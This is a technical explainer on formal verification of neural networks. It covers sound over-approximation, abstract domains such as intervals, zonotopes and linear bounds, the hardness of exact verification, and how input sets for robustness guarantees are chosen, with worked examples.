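# Sound Safety Guarantees from Coarse Abstractions of Neural Networks

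## What it means for an abstraction to be sound

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so it is impossible to test every input. Most practical methods instead replace the network's exact behaviour with an abstraction, which is something simpler that includes that behaviour. Examples are a range of possible values for each neuron, or a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the abstraction includes everything the original network can do, and everything it includes is safe, then the original is safe too, however crude the abstraction is.

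Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the idea in Grenoble in the 1970s, before it was applied to neural networks, as a theory of computer programs called abstract interpretation. It gained wide acceptance only after 2000, when tools built on it began to prove that large industrial programs, including software at Airbus, were free of whole classes of error (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, *History of Abstract Interpretation*, 2021).

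### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines each layer as a function that takes a vector x, computes Ax + b, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. The weight matrix A and bias vector b normally come from training. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the network is a composition of functions, f = fₖ ∘ … ∘ f₁. In a ReLU network the activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, though the last layer often has no activation.

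Bollig gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, the network computes max(x₁, x₂). Bollig then keeps the same shape but uses weights like 0.33 and −1.03, and it is no longer clear what function the network computes. Trained networks are like the second case, with far more weights.

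A specification is a set X of inputs and a condition that the output must meet on all of them. If Y is the set of outputs that meet the condition, and f(X) is the set of all outputs the network produces from X, then the specification requires that f(X) ⊆ Y. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) state the problem this way in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. A verification query is a network plus a specification. A verifier may prove the inclusion, refute it by producing an input in X whose output lies outside Y, or return "unknown".

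The best-known specifications come from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the position and speed of a nearby intruder and scores every possible advisory, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or faster. Infinitely many situations meet these conditions, so no finite set of tests can check them all.

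### Certainty in one direction

Suppose f(X) is too complicated to compute, but we can compute a simpler set S that contains it. S is an over-approximation of f(X). If S ⊆ Y, then f(X) ⊆ S ⊆ Y, so the specification holds no matter how much larger S is than f(X).

The converse does not hold, because a point of S that lies outside Y may be a real output of the network or an extra point introduced by the simplification, and S alone is not enough to tell which. Urban (2025) illustrates this in *Abstract Interpretation* with a shopping bill. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, and a shopper who rounds each price up to the next ten dollars gets a total of $90. The true total is $75.60. A shopper with $100 can rely on the rough sum, because the bill is at most $90. For a shopper with $80, the rough sum raises a false alarm, since it is over $80 but the true total is not.

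A method is sound if every "verified" answer it gives is true. Over-approximation makes a method sound if the error goes in the right direction for the condition being checked. For example, a smaller network that always outputs more than the original can be used to prove that a score stays below 1,500, but not that it stays above any threshold. An input that violates the condition in the smaller network but not in the original is a spurious counterexample, or false alarm.

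### From one operation to the whole network

To obtain a set that contains f(X) without first knowing f(X), the Cousots proposed running the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves. They presented this method in full in 1977.

The descriptions come from an abstract domain, a family of shapes for enclosing sets. The simplest domain consists of boxes, which give each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Other domains, such as zonotopes, can also express relations between neurons. Concretization, written γ, maps a shape D to the set γ(D) of all points inside it. Abstraction, written α, maps a set C of points to a shape that encloses it. Singh and colleagues give the example of two neurons whose values are either (0, 1) or (3, −9). The abstraction of these two points is the box [0, 3] × [−9, 1], and concretizing that box gives back the two points along with infinitely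 many others, such as (1, 0).

In the classical theory α and γ form a Galois connection. For every set C and every shape D,

α(C) ⊑ D if and only if C ⊆ γ(D),

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as", which for boxes is just "lies inside". Two things follow. Taking D = α(C) makes the left side trivially true, so C ⊆ γ(α(C)), which means that abstraction never loses a point. And if any other shape D also encloses C, then α(C) ⊑ D, so α(C) is the tightest enclosure available. Boxes have this property, but many useful families don't. There is no smallest polygon around a disc, for instance, since one can always shave a corner off any polygon that contains it. Singh and colleagues note that in the domains people use for neural networks a smallest element typically does not exist, and they therefore ask only for C ⊆ γ(α(C)). Soundness needs no more than that. The Galois connection adds a promise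 about precision.

Next, each operation g in the network needs a counterpart that works on shapes. This counterpart is an abstract transformer (the name has nothing to do with the transformer architecture of language models). An abstract transformer T is sound for g if, for every shape D,

g(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)).

An abstract operation is sound if applying the real operation to any point in the input shape gives a point in the output shape. For boxes, the ReLU rule maps each interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The subtraction rule is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. The lower bound is the smallest first number minus the largest second number, and the upper bound is the largest first number minus the smallest second number.

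A designer can check this condition for each operation separately, and if every operation satisfies it, so does the whole network. Let T₁ be sound for the first layer f₁ and T₂ for the second layer f₂, and start from a shape D that encloses the input set. Soundness of T₁ gives f₁(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T₁(D)). Applying f₂ to both sides preserves the inclusion, because adding inputs cannot remove outputs, so f₂(f₁(γ(D))) ⊆ f₂(γ(T₁(D))). Soundness of T₂ then puts the right-hand side inside γ(T₂(T₁(D))). The same step works for any number of further layers. The enclosure may become less precise at every layer, but it still contains every reachable value.

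Programs with loops are harder to analyze. Giacobazzi and Ranzato describe an early example in which the interval for a loop counter grows from [1, 1] to [1, 3] to [1, 5] and would keep growing forever. Radhia Cousot's solution was to jump straight to [1, +∞]. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers and no loops, so a single pass from input to output is enough. All of this assumes arithmetic on real numbers, and rounding by computers is a separate problem.

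### Why x − x is not zero

For any number x in [0, 1], x − x is 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each operand, here [0, 1] for both, so its subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This result is sound because it contains 0, but it is much wider than the exact answer.

The precision is lost when the box represents the two copies of x. The two copies form a pair (a, b), and the pairs that can occur all have a = b, so they lie on the diagonal of a square. The smallest box that contains this diagonal is the whole square, which includes pairs such as (1, 0) that no x produces. The subtraction loses no further precision, because every number in [−1, 1] is the difference of some pair in the square. Each step is therefore as precise as a box allows, but together they give an interval of length 2 where the exact result is a single point. Singh and colleagues state the general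 fact that the composition of two best abstract transformers may not be the best one for the combined operation.

The same thing happens in Bollig's network for max(x₁, x₂). With both inputs in [0, 1], the three hidden neurons get the bounds [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0], and the output gets [0, 2], though its true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1, which forces x₂ to be 0, and ReLU(x₂) = 1, which forces x₂ to be 1. The boxes don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x₂. They are therefore enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 1.5, which is also true.

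### Approximations that break soundness

Plenty of good approximations give no guarantee at all. Consider a network with one input in [0, 1] and three ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − 1,000,000 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x))).

The inner sum is the distance from x to 1/3, so f is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 1 around x = 1/3, about two millionths wide. The specification that the output never exceeds 0.5 is therefore false, but a test on a thousand random inputs will miss the spike with a probability of about 99.8%. An average-case approximation can also be misleading. The constant function 0 differs from f by only one millionth on average, an excellent fit by the usual standards of machine learning, yet it satisfies the specification. Interval arithmetic bounds both the distance and the output by [0, 1], so it does not verify the false specification. The output bounds happen to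 be exact.

An under-approximation is a simpler set that lies inside the true one, and sampling is an extreme case. Under-approximations are useful for finding violations rather than for proving safety. Katz and colleagues describe one in which the verifier trims a small ε from both ends of a variable's range. This can leave a ReLU always on or always off, which makes it easier to handle. Any violation in the trimmed range is also a violation of the original, but if there is none, the original may still have one in the part that the verifier cut away.

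### Two meanings of "complete"

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A verifier that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound, and so would an abstraction that allowed every output to be any real number. The additional property people want is often called completeness, but researchers use that word for two different things.

A complete verifier is a sound method that, given enough time, settles every query in its class as true or false. Katz and colleagues prove that their algorithm Reluplex has this property for ReLU networks with linear specifications. The proof uses the fact that each ReLU is either on (output equals input) or off (output is zero). Once the verifier has assumed a state for every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and a standard method for linear inequalities can check that case. There are finitely many combinations of states, so the search ends. No complete verifier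 exists for ordinary programs in general, because their verification is undecidable.

In abstract interpretation, completeness is a property of the abstraction and means that it loses no information, a notion that goes back to a 1979 paper by the Cousots. Singh and colleagues require g(γ(D)) = γ(T(D)) for every shape D, whereas soundness requires only g(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)). "Exact" is a less confusing word than "complete", and a weaker condition is enough for most purposes. An abstraction is exact for a given network and input set if its output bounds equal the true ones. In this sense, boxes are exact for the spike but not for the maximum.

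A complete verifier can use very loose abstractions, as long as it splits the problem into smaller cases whenever they fail. Computing exact bounds on one network does not make a method complete, because it may fail on another.

### The price of exactness

Coarse abstractions are useful even though complete verifiers exist, because a complete verifier may have to check too many cases. Each collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of the splitting into cases in practice, but Katz and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can be expected to always avoid it, because finding a violating input is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all.

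The proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Each variable x becomes an input with the value 0 or 1, and its negation becomes 1 − x. A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses. It can reach n exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so anyone who could quickly check whether the output is always below n could quickly solve 3-SAT.

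One gap remains because a network's inputs are real numbers and might equal 1/2. Katz and colleagues tried to rule this out by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 1/2 also meets that requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the published proof and repaired them, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since they prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when that number has a fixed limit.

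*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one input in [0, 1] and layers at most four neurons wide. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose lowest output is 0 if the formula has a solution and at least 1/2 if it has none. A method that always found the lowest output to within less than 1/4 would therefore solve 3-SAT, so even approximate bounds are hard to compute if their accuracy must be guaranteed. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reaches the same threshold of 1/4 for networks that take their own output as the next input.

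Unless P = NP, a sound method must therefore be slow or loose on some ReLU networks. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are often easier to verify than networks built to encode logic problems. Reluplex proved several properties of the 300-ReLU networks, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Verifiers that accept some looseness have handled much larger networks, and Singh and colleagues cite analyses of networks with up to a million neurons.

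## Choosing the set of inputs a guarantee covers

A proof that f(X) ⊆ Y covers only the inputs in X. Whoever writes the specification chooses X, and a verifier cannot check that choice. People usually care about a set that has no exact definition, such as all photographs of a stop sign or all the ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. X is a mathematical stand-in for that set.

Ideally, X over-approximates the intended set, so that the proof covers every input that matters. A designer can prove that a box contains every value reachable inside a network, but not that one contains every photograph of a stop sign, because the set of such photographs has no formal definition.

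### Small balls around one image

Most verification work uses a set that is easy to write down: everything within a small distance of one chosen input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition. Let f be a classifier whose answer is the class with the highest score. Then f is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if for every x₀

‖x₀ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x).

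The usual distance is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the "ball" is a cube with sides of length 2ε. With ε = 2/255, each colour value of each pixel can rise or fall by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, independently of the others.

These balls suit the problem they came from, in which an attacker makes changes too small to see. They exclude most changes that occur in real images, since moving the camera slightly or dimming the lights changes many pixels by more than two steps. Local robustness also doesn't require the classification to be correct, so a network that mistakes a dog for a cat throughout the ball still counts as locally robust. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because it is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

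Larger balls cover more inputs, but they are harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The benchmarks include two classifiers of the same design for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The one trained for a radius of 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the one trained for 8/255 has 35.49%. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that a ball can also be so large that it includes images distorted beyond recognition, for which the original label is no longer correct.

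### Images from a generator or a camera model

Rain or dusk changes thousands of pixels together, in a pattern that no simple formula describes. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) describes such changes with a generative model. The generator G takes a clean image x and a short vector z, and produces an altered image G(x, z). For a given x, the input set is all the images G(x, z) with z in a small ball. The verifier attaches the generator to the front of the classifier and treats the two as one network with input z, so the ordinary methods apply. One of the contest's benchmarks does this for shear, which slants handwritten digits.

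Another benchmark uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator replaces the camera, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for changes in the surroundings. Four inputs are far easier to handle than a whole image, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may leave out conditions such as a wet taxiway.

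According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), if a generator's training goes well enough, then with high probability every real altered image lies within a small distance β of some generated one, where β depends on the training loss. A real image that close to a verified one may still be outside the verified set, so to cover it the verifier would have to add a ball of radius β around every generated image. Even then, the coverage would hold only with high probability.

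The MetaRoom benchmark models camera motion without a learned generator, by computing images of a room from a dense cloud of measured points. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves, and these ranges define a box of inputs. The camera moves along a single line or turns about a single axis, so its images form a curve, but the box around them has 5,376 dimensions and consists almost entirely of images that no camera position produces. The movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

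### Every state of a controller

For some control systems, a verifier can check every state within fixed bounds. The contest's cersyve benchmark, from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), covers nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions. For each task, a network called a safety certificate marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state breaks the safety constraint, and that from any marked state the controller's next step leads to another marked state. If both hold, then by induction a system that starts in a marked state never breaks the constraint.

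The second condition depends on how the system moves, so the developers build the control policy and a model of the dynamics into the network they verify. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 12 cersyve queries, proving six and refuting six. As long as the system stays within the bounds, the set leaves out none of its states. The gap between the mathematics and reality lies in the model of the dynamics, which for a robot dog is itself a neural network fitted to data.

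### Boxes around paraphrases

Text has no obvious notion of a small change. EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, but users can ask in countless ways. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper from Casadio's group, gives examples like "Am I speaking with a person?" The group's safeNLP benchmark includes a small classifier that could recognise such questions before they reach a chatbot, so that a tightly controlled system can answer them. A second classifier recognises medical questions, to keep the chatbot from giving harmful advice.

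Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, supplies the classifier's input, which is a point in 30 dimensions. The classifier has 128 hidden ReLUs and two outputs, one for each class. Casadio and colleagues build an input set from a sentence like "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" as follows:

1. A program generates variations by deleting, repeating or reordering words, changing the grammar, or adding typos. A chatbot called Vicuna adds full rephrasings.
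2. Sentence-BERT turns the original and its variations into points.
3. The input set is the smallest box that contains all these points, running from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate. The researchers first rotate the axes to make the box fit more tightly.

The specification requires the classifier to put every point of the box in the positive class, meaning "this is a question about being a robot" or "this is a medical question". The contest uses 1,080 such boxes and allows 20 seconds for each. The proof starts from Sentence-BERT's output, so it does not cover Sentence-BERT itself.

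### Questions that the box leaves out

A new paraphrase may fall outside every box. To measure how often this happens, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variations of the robot questions and counted how many fell inside various input sets. They also recorded how many of the sets ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, could verify for a classifier with ordinary training.

| Input set | Number of boxes | Proved by ERAN | Variations inside |
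|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes around each question, ε = 0.005 | 3,400 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cubes around each question, ε = 0.05 | 3,400 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Boxes around word-level variations | 3,400 | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box around all questions, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 1 | 0% | 50.91% |

Most proofs succeed with the smallest cubes, but they cover almost nothing that a user might type. The boxes around word-level variations have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, yet they contain more of the variations and are easier to prove, so shape matters as well as size. Marabou, a complete verifier built on Reluplex, proved 11.69% of these boxes, and 45.12% after the researchers trained the classifier on them.

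The last column counts variations inside any box, proved or not. In a later experiment, the researchers built boxes from typos, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings together, and counted only variations inside proved boxes. For their best classifiers, the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the variations of robot questions and 70.6% of those of medical questions. Even these figures probably overestimate coverage for real users, because the same kinds of automatic rewriting produced both the boxes and the test sentences.

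### Points that the box should not contain

Most points in the embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. The box makes this worse because a sentence and six variations give seven points, which span at most six dimensions, while the box around them extends in all 30 and has about a billion corners. The classifier has to be right at every corner. If it is wrong at one, the verifier reports a genuine error, but perhaps one that no user could trigger. For one medical classifier, the verifier CORA verified 29.10% of the boxes and 55.73% of the zonotopes, which enclose the same variations more closely.

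A box may also contain real sentences that differ in meaning from the ones it is meant to cover. Casadio and colleagues found that the variation "You a chump" landed in a verified box of robot questions, so the proof guarantees that the classifier gets this sentence wrong. Such cases were rare among the sentences they tried. At most three of the 3,400 robot boxes contained one, and none of the medical boxes did. Here an error only means that the chatbot tells users it is a chatbot when they didn't ask. But if a dangerous request landed in a box meant for harmless ones, the proof would guarantee that the classifier labels it harmless.

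Some of these errors come from the paraphrases. Vicuna turned a question about whether the user was talking to a human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings in the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer belonged to their class, and the other 24%. If such a sentence stays in the list, the box expands to include it.

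### From one neighbourhood to all inputs

All the guarantees for images and text so far are local, meaning they hold only near a chosen example. A certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images is good statistical evidence that a verifier could prove robustness around roughly two thirds of new images of the same kind, but a proof for any particular new image would need its own run of the verifier. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers ideally want to know about all "relevant" balls (neighborhoods around inputs) and proposes verifying them in groups.

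Covering every input with small balls quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. If each input lies between 0 and 1, ten cubes of radius ε = 0.05 fit along each side, so it takes 100 cubes to fill two dimensions, a million to fill six and 10³⁰ to fill thirty. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and covering all possible images with balls of radius 2/255 would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ proofs. In safeNLP, the region enclosing all the training sentences of the robot dataset has a volume of 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, and the average box around word-level variations has a volume of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰. Filling the region would take about 5 × 10²⁵ such boxes, even if they fitted together perfectly.

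These counts overstate the problem in one respect, because a verifier doesn't have to use equal boxes. It can settle a large region in one step if the network is far from violating the condition there, and split only the difficult regions. This makes it feasible to check claims about wide ranges of inputs when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five, and in 2026 three tools settled all 186 of the contest's queries about them, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

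Faster verifiers alone would not make it possible to prove that an image or text network is correct on all inputs. That proof needs a rule that gives the right answer for every input, and nobody has such a rule for photographs or sentences. A local specification takes the right answer from a labelled example instead. For a controller, the safety constraint provides the rule.

Global robustness avoids the need for a rule by comparing the network's outputs on different inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as the requirement that any two inputs in a box that are within ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other. Only a classifier that gives every input the same class can meet the stricter demand that nearby inputs always get the same class. If one changes a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in small steps, the class has to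 switch at some step. Researchers therefore often apply the demand only to inputs on which the network is confident.

Such a property is also harder to verify because it concerns two runs of the network. Bounding each run separately ignores that the two inputs are close, much as interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x in x − x as unrelated. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for the confidence-based global property could handle at most tens.

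## Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Most verifiers use intervals, zonotopes or linear bounds to carry an input set through a network, because these shapes are easy to compute with. All three reached roughly their present form for neural networks between 2018 and 2021. They differ mainly in how much they record about the relations between neurons.

A network with two inputs is enough to see the differences. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the network computes

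z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂),

y = h₁ + h₂.

If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The exact range of y is therefore [0, 2], so the network satisfies both the specification y ≤ 3.5 and the specification y ≤ 2.5.

### Intervals

Interval analysis, or interval bound propagation, carries boxes through the network. Pulina and Tacchella applied it to neural networks as early as 2010. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give a compact rule for a whole affine layer. In a slightly rearranged form, it describes the box by its centre c and its radius r, so that neuron i lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. The layer Ax + b then produces a box with

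centre Ac + b and radius |A|r,

where |A| is the matrix A without its minus signs. The signs don't matter for the radius because an uncertain input widens the output whether its weight is positive or negative. A ReLU then raises any negative bound to zero.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ both get the interval [−2, 2], h₁ and h₂ get [0, 2], and y gets [0, 4]. These bounds prove neither specification. No input actually gives y = 4, because z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2, which requires x₁ = 2, a value outside the input set.

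The analysis needs two matrix-vector products per layer, so it costs about twice as much as running the network once.

### Zonotopes

Program analysis has long had richer shapes than boxes, such as octagons, but Singh and colleagues note that octagons are no more precise than boxes on affine layers and cost more. Zonotopes handle those layers exactly. A zonotope describes every neuron in terms of the same noise symbols ε₁, …, εᵣ, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]:

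x = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aᵣεᵣ.

The neuron's range is a₀ plus or minus |a₁| + … + |aᵣ|. Two neurons that share a symbol vary together, and a box discards this dependence. A weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind, so an affine layer loses no precision. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

For a ReLU, the verifier computes the range [l, u] of its input z. If l ≥ 0, it keeps the expression for z, and if u ≤ 0, it replaces the expression with 0. Both steps are exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is on for some inputs in the set and off for others, and the neuron is called unstable. The ReLU's graph over [l, u] then has a kink, so no zonotope can represent it exactly.

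AI2, a verifier that Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018, worked through the ReLUs of a layer one after another, treating the "on" and "off" parts separately and then joining them. DeepZ, from the same year, has a single formula that applies to all the neurons in a layer at once. It encloses the kinked graph in the parallelogram with the smallest area:

h = λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(u − l),

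where ε′ is a new noise symbol for that neuron. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ = ½ and μ = 1. This gives

h₁ = ½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃,

h₂ = ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄,

y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

The two ε₂ terms cancel, so the range of y is 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The zonotope proves that y ≤ 3.5, but not that y ≤ 2.5.

The zonotope analysis also fails to prove that y, a sum of ReLUs, is never negative, because the parallelogram extends below zero and allows h to be −1 at z = −2. Interval analysis can prove this. Intervals and zonotopes are therefore incomparable, since each proves something here that the other can't. Every actual output lies in both ranges, so a verifier can run both analyses and intersect the results to get [0, 3].

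Singh and colleagues give a classification example in which the first of two scores should always be higher than the second. The intervals for the scores, [0.6, 2.3] and [−1.3, 1.6], overlap, so comparing them does not prove this. With a zonotope, the verifier can subtract the second score's expression from the first's and show that the difference is at least 0.11. But much of the benefit comes from bounding the difference directly. The difference is 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden neurons, so the interval bounds h₁ ≤ 1.3 and h₂ ≥ 0 alone give a difference of at least 0.2.

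Zonotopes need more memory and time than intervals because every noise symbol adds a column of coefficients, and each affine layer multiplies every column by A. The number of columns starts at one per input, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and grows by one with each unstable neuron.

### Linear bounds traced back to the input

A relaxation replaces a nonlinear operation with looser constraints that still admit all of its true input-output pairs. For an unstable ReLU with z in [l, u], the tightest convex choice is the triangle relaxation:

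h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two constraints follow the graph of the ReLU, and the third is the line joining its endpoints. With a triangle for every unstable neuron, finding the largest possible output becomes a linear program that standard solvers can handle. But the verifier needs l and u for each neuron before it can construct its triangle, and finding the best values takes two linear programs per neuron.

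A method that needs less computation keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. Two groups published versions of it, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), which Baader and colleagues point out are mathematically identical. Its shapes are restricted polyhedra, an abstract domain that Cousot and Halbwachs introduced in 1978, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). General polyhedra need too much computation for large networks, because the best possible ReLU step has exponential complexity.

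For an unstable neuron, the upper bound is the top edge of the triangle. The lower bound is h ≥ αz, where α is usually 0 or 1. A common rule is to choose the α that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, so α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l.

To bound an output, the verifier starts at the end of the network and repeatedly replaces each neuron with its bound in terms of the previous layer. This is called back-substitution. In the example, the upper bound for each ReLU is ½z + 1, so

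y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel because the verifier inserts numbers only at the end. If a neuron has a negative weight, an upper bound on the output requires that neuron's lower bound. With α = 0, the lower bounds are h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0. The resulting interval, [0, 3], again proves the bound of 3.5 but not 2.5.

The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. Here l = −u, so the area rule gives a tie, and choosing α = 1 for both neurons would give y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which shows only that y is at least −2. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, instead of using a fixed rule. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any point. In the example, the lower bound on y is −2 times the larger of the two slopes, and it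 rises to 0 as both slopes go to 0.

Back-substitution for one neuron takes time proportional to the number of layers and to the square of their width. The verifier repeats it for the neurons in every layer because it needs the bounds l and u for each ReLU. For L layers of n neurons each, the total work grows roughly as n³L², though GPUs can do much of it in parallel.

### Where the precision goes

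Intervals lose precision at affine layers for the same reason they do on x − x. In the two-neuron example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that can occur form a diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and the box around it has twice the area. This loss can compound across layers. If a second affine layer computes z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the results are 2x₁ and 2x₂, which range over [−2, 2], but intervals give [−4, 4]. Each further pair of such layers doubles the width of the true range and quadruples the width of the interval. After ten pairs, the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range, while zonotopes and linear bounds are still exact.

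Those two domains lose precision only at unstable neurons. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs in the example output 1, but their upper bounds allow 1.5 each, so y can reach 3 in the abstraction. The full triangles also allow 1.5, so a linear program over them gives [0, 3] too.

The remaining error comes from handling the two neurons separately. Every point of the diamond satisfies h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which would give the exact maximum of 2. But a verifier that relaxes each ReLU over its own interval cannot use this bound, because it must also cover the corner z₁ = z₂ = 2 of the box, where h₁ + h₂ is 4 and x₁ + 1 = ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1 is only 3. Multi-neuron relaxations treat groups of ReLUs together, so they can include such joint constraints, but they need more computation as the groups grow. Baader and colleagues prove that for some simple functions, every ReLU network loses precision under single-neuron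 relaxations.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. Geometric loss arises when the enclosure contains values that the neurons can't reach, such as the corners of the box around the diamond. Functional loss arises when the linear bounds are looser than that enclosure requires. The paper shows that α-CROWN's bounds for a ReLU layer have no functional loss over a box if the slopes are optimal. A better enclosure can therefore fix the upper bound in the example, but better slopes can't.

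Both sources of error get worse with depth. Suppose the network has another neuron that computes max(0, y − 2.5). This neuron is always off because y never exceeds 2. But linear bounds show only that y is at most 3, so the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable and allow outputs up to 0.5. With interval bounds, it must allow outputs up to 1.5. Loose bounds in one layer thus make stable neurons in the next layer appear unstable. They also make each relaxation looser. The gap between an unstable ReLU and its upper bound is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), so doubling both l and u doubles the gap.

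### Adding constraints to a zonotope

Constrained zonotopes can remove points that a ReLU cannot reach. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how they do this by adding two conditions for each unstable neuron, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. In the example, these conditions cut the parallelogram down to the triangle, so the range of y shrinks from [−1, 3] to [0, 3].

However, the noise symbols can no longer vary independently, so the verifier has to solve linear programs to find a neuron's range instead of adding up absolute values. Star sets, another generalization of zonotopes, have the same advantage and drawback. Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed CLAD, a more recent constrained domain, in 2026.

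### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations are at the expensive end of the scale. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed one that works for any ReLU network. It uses the fact that h = max(0, z) is equivalent to three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz.

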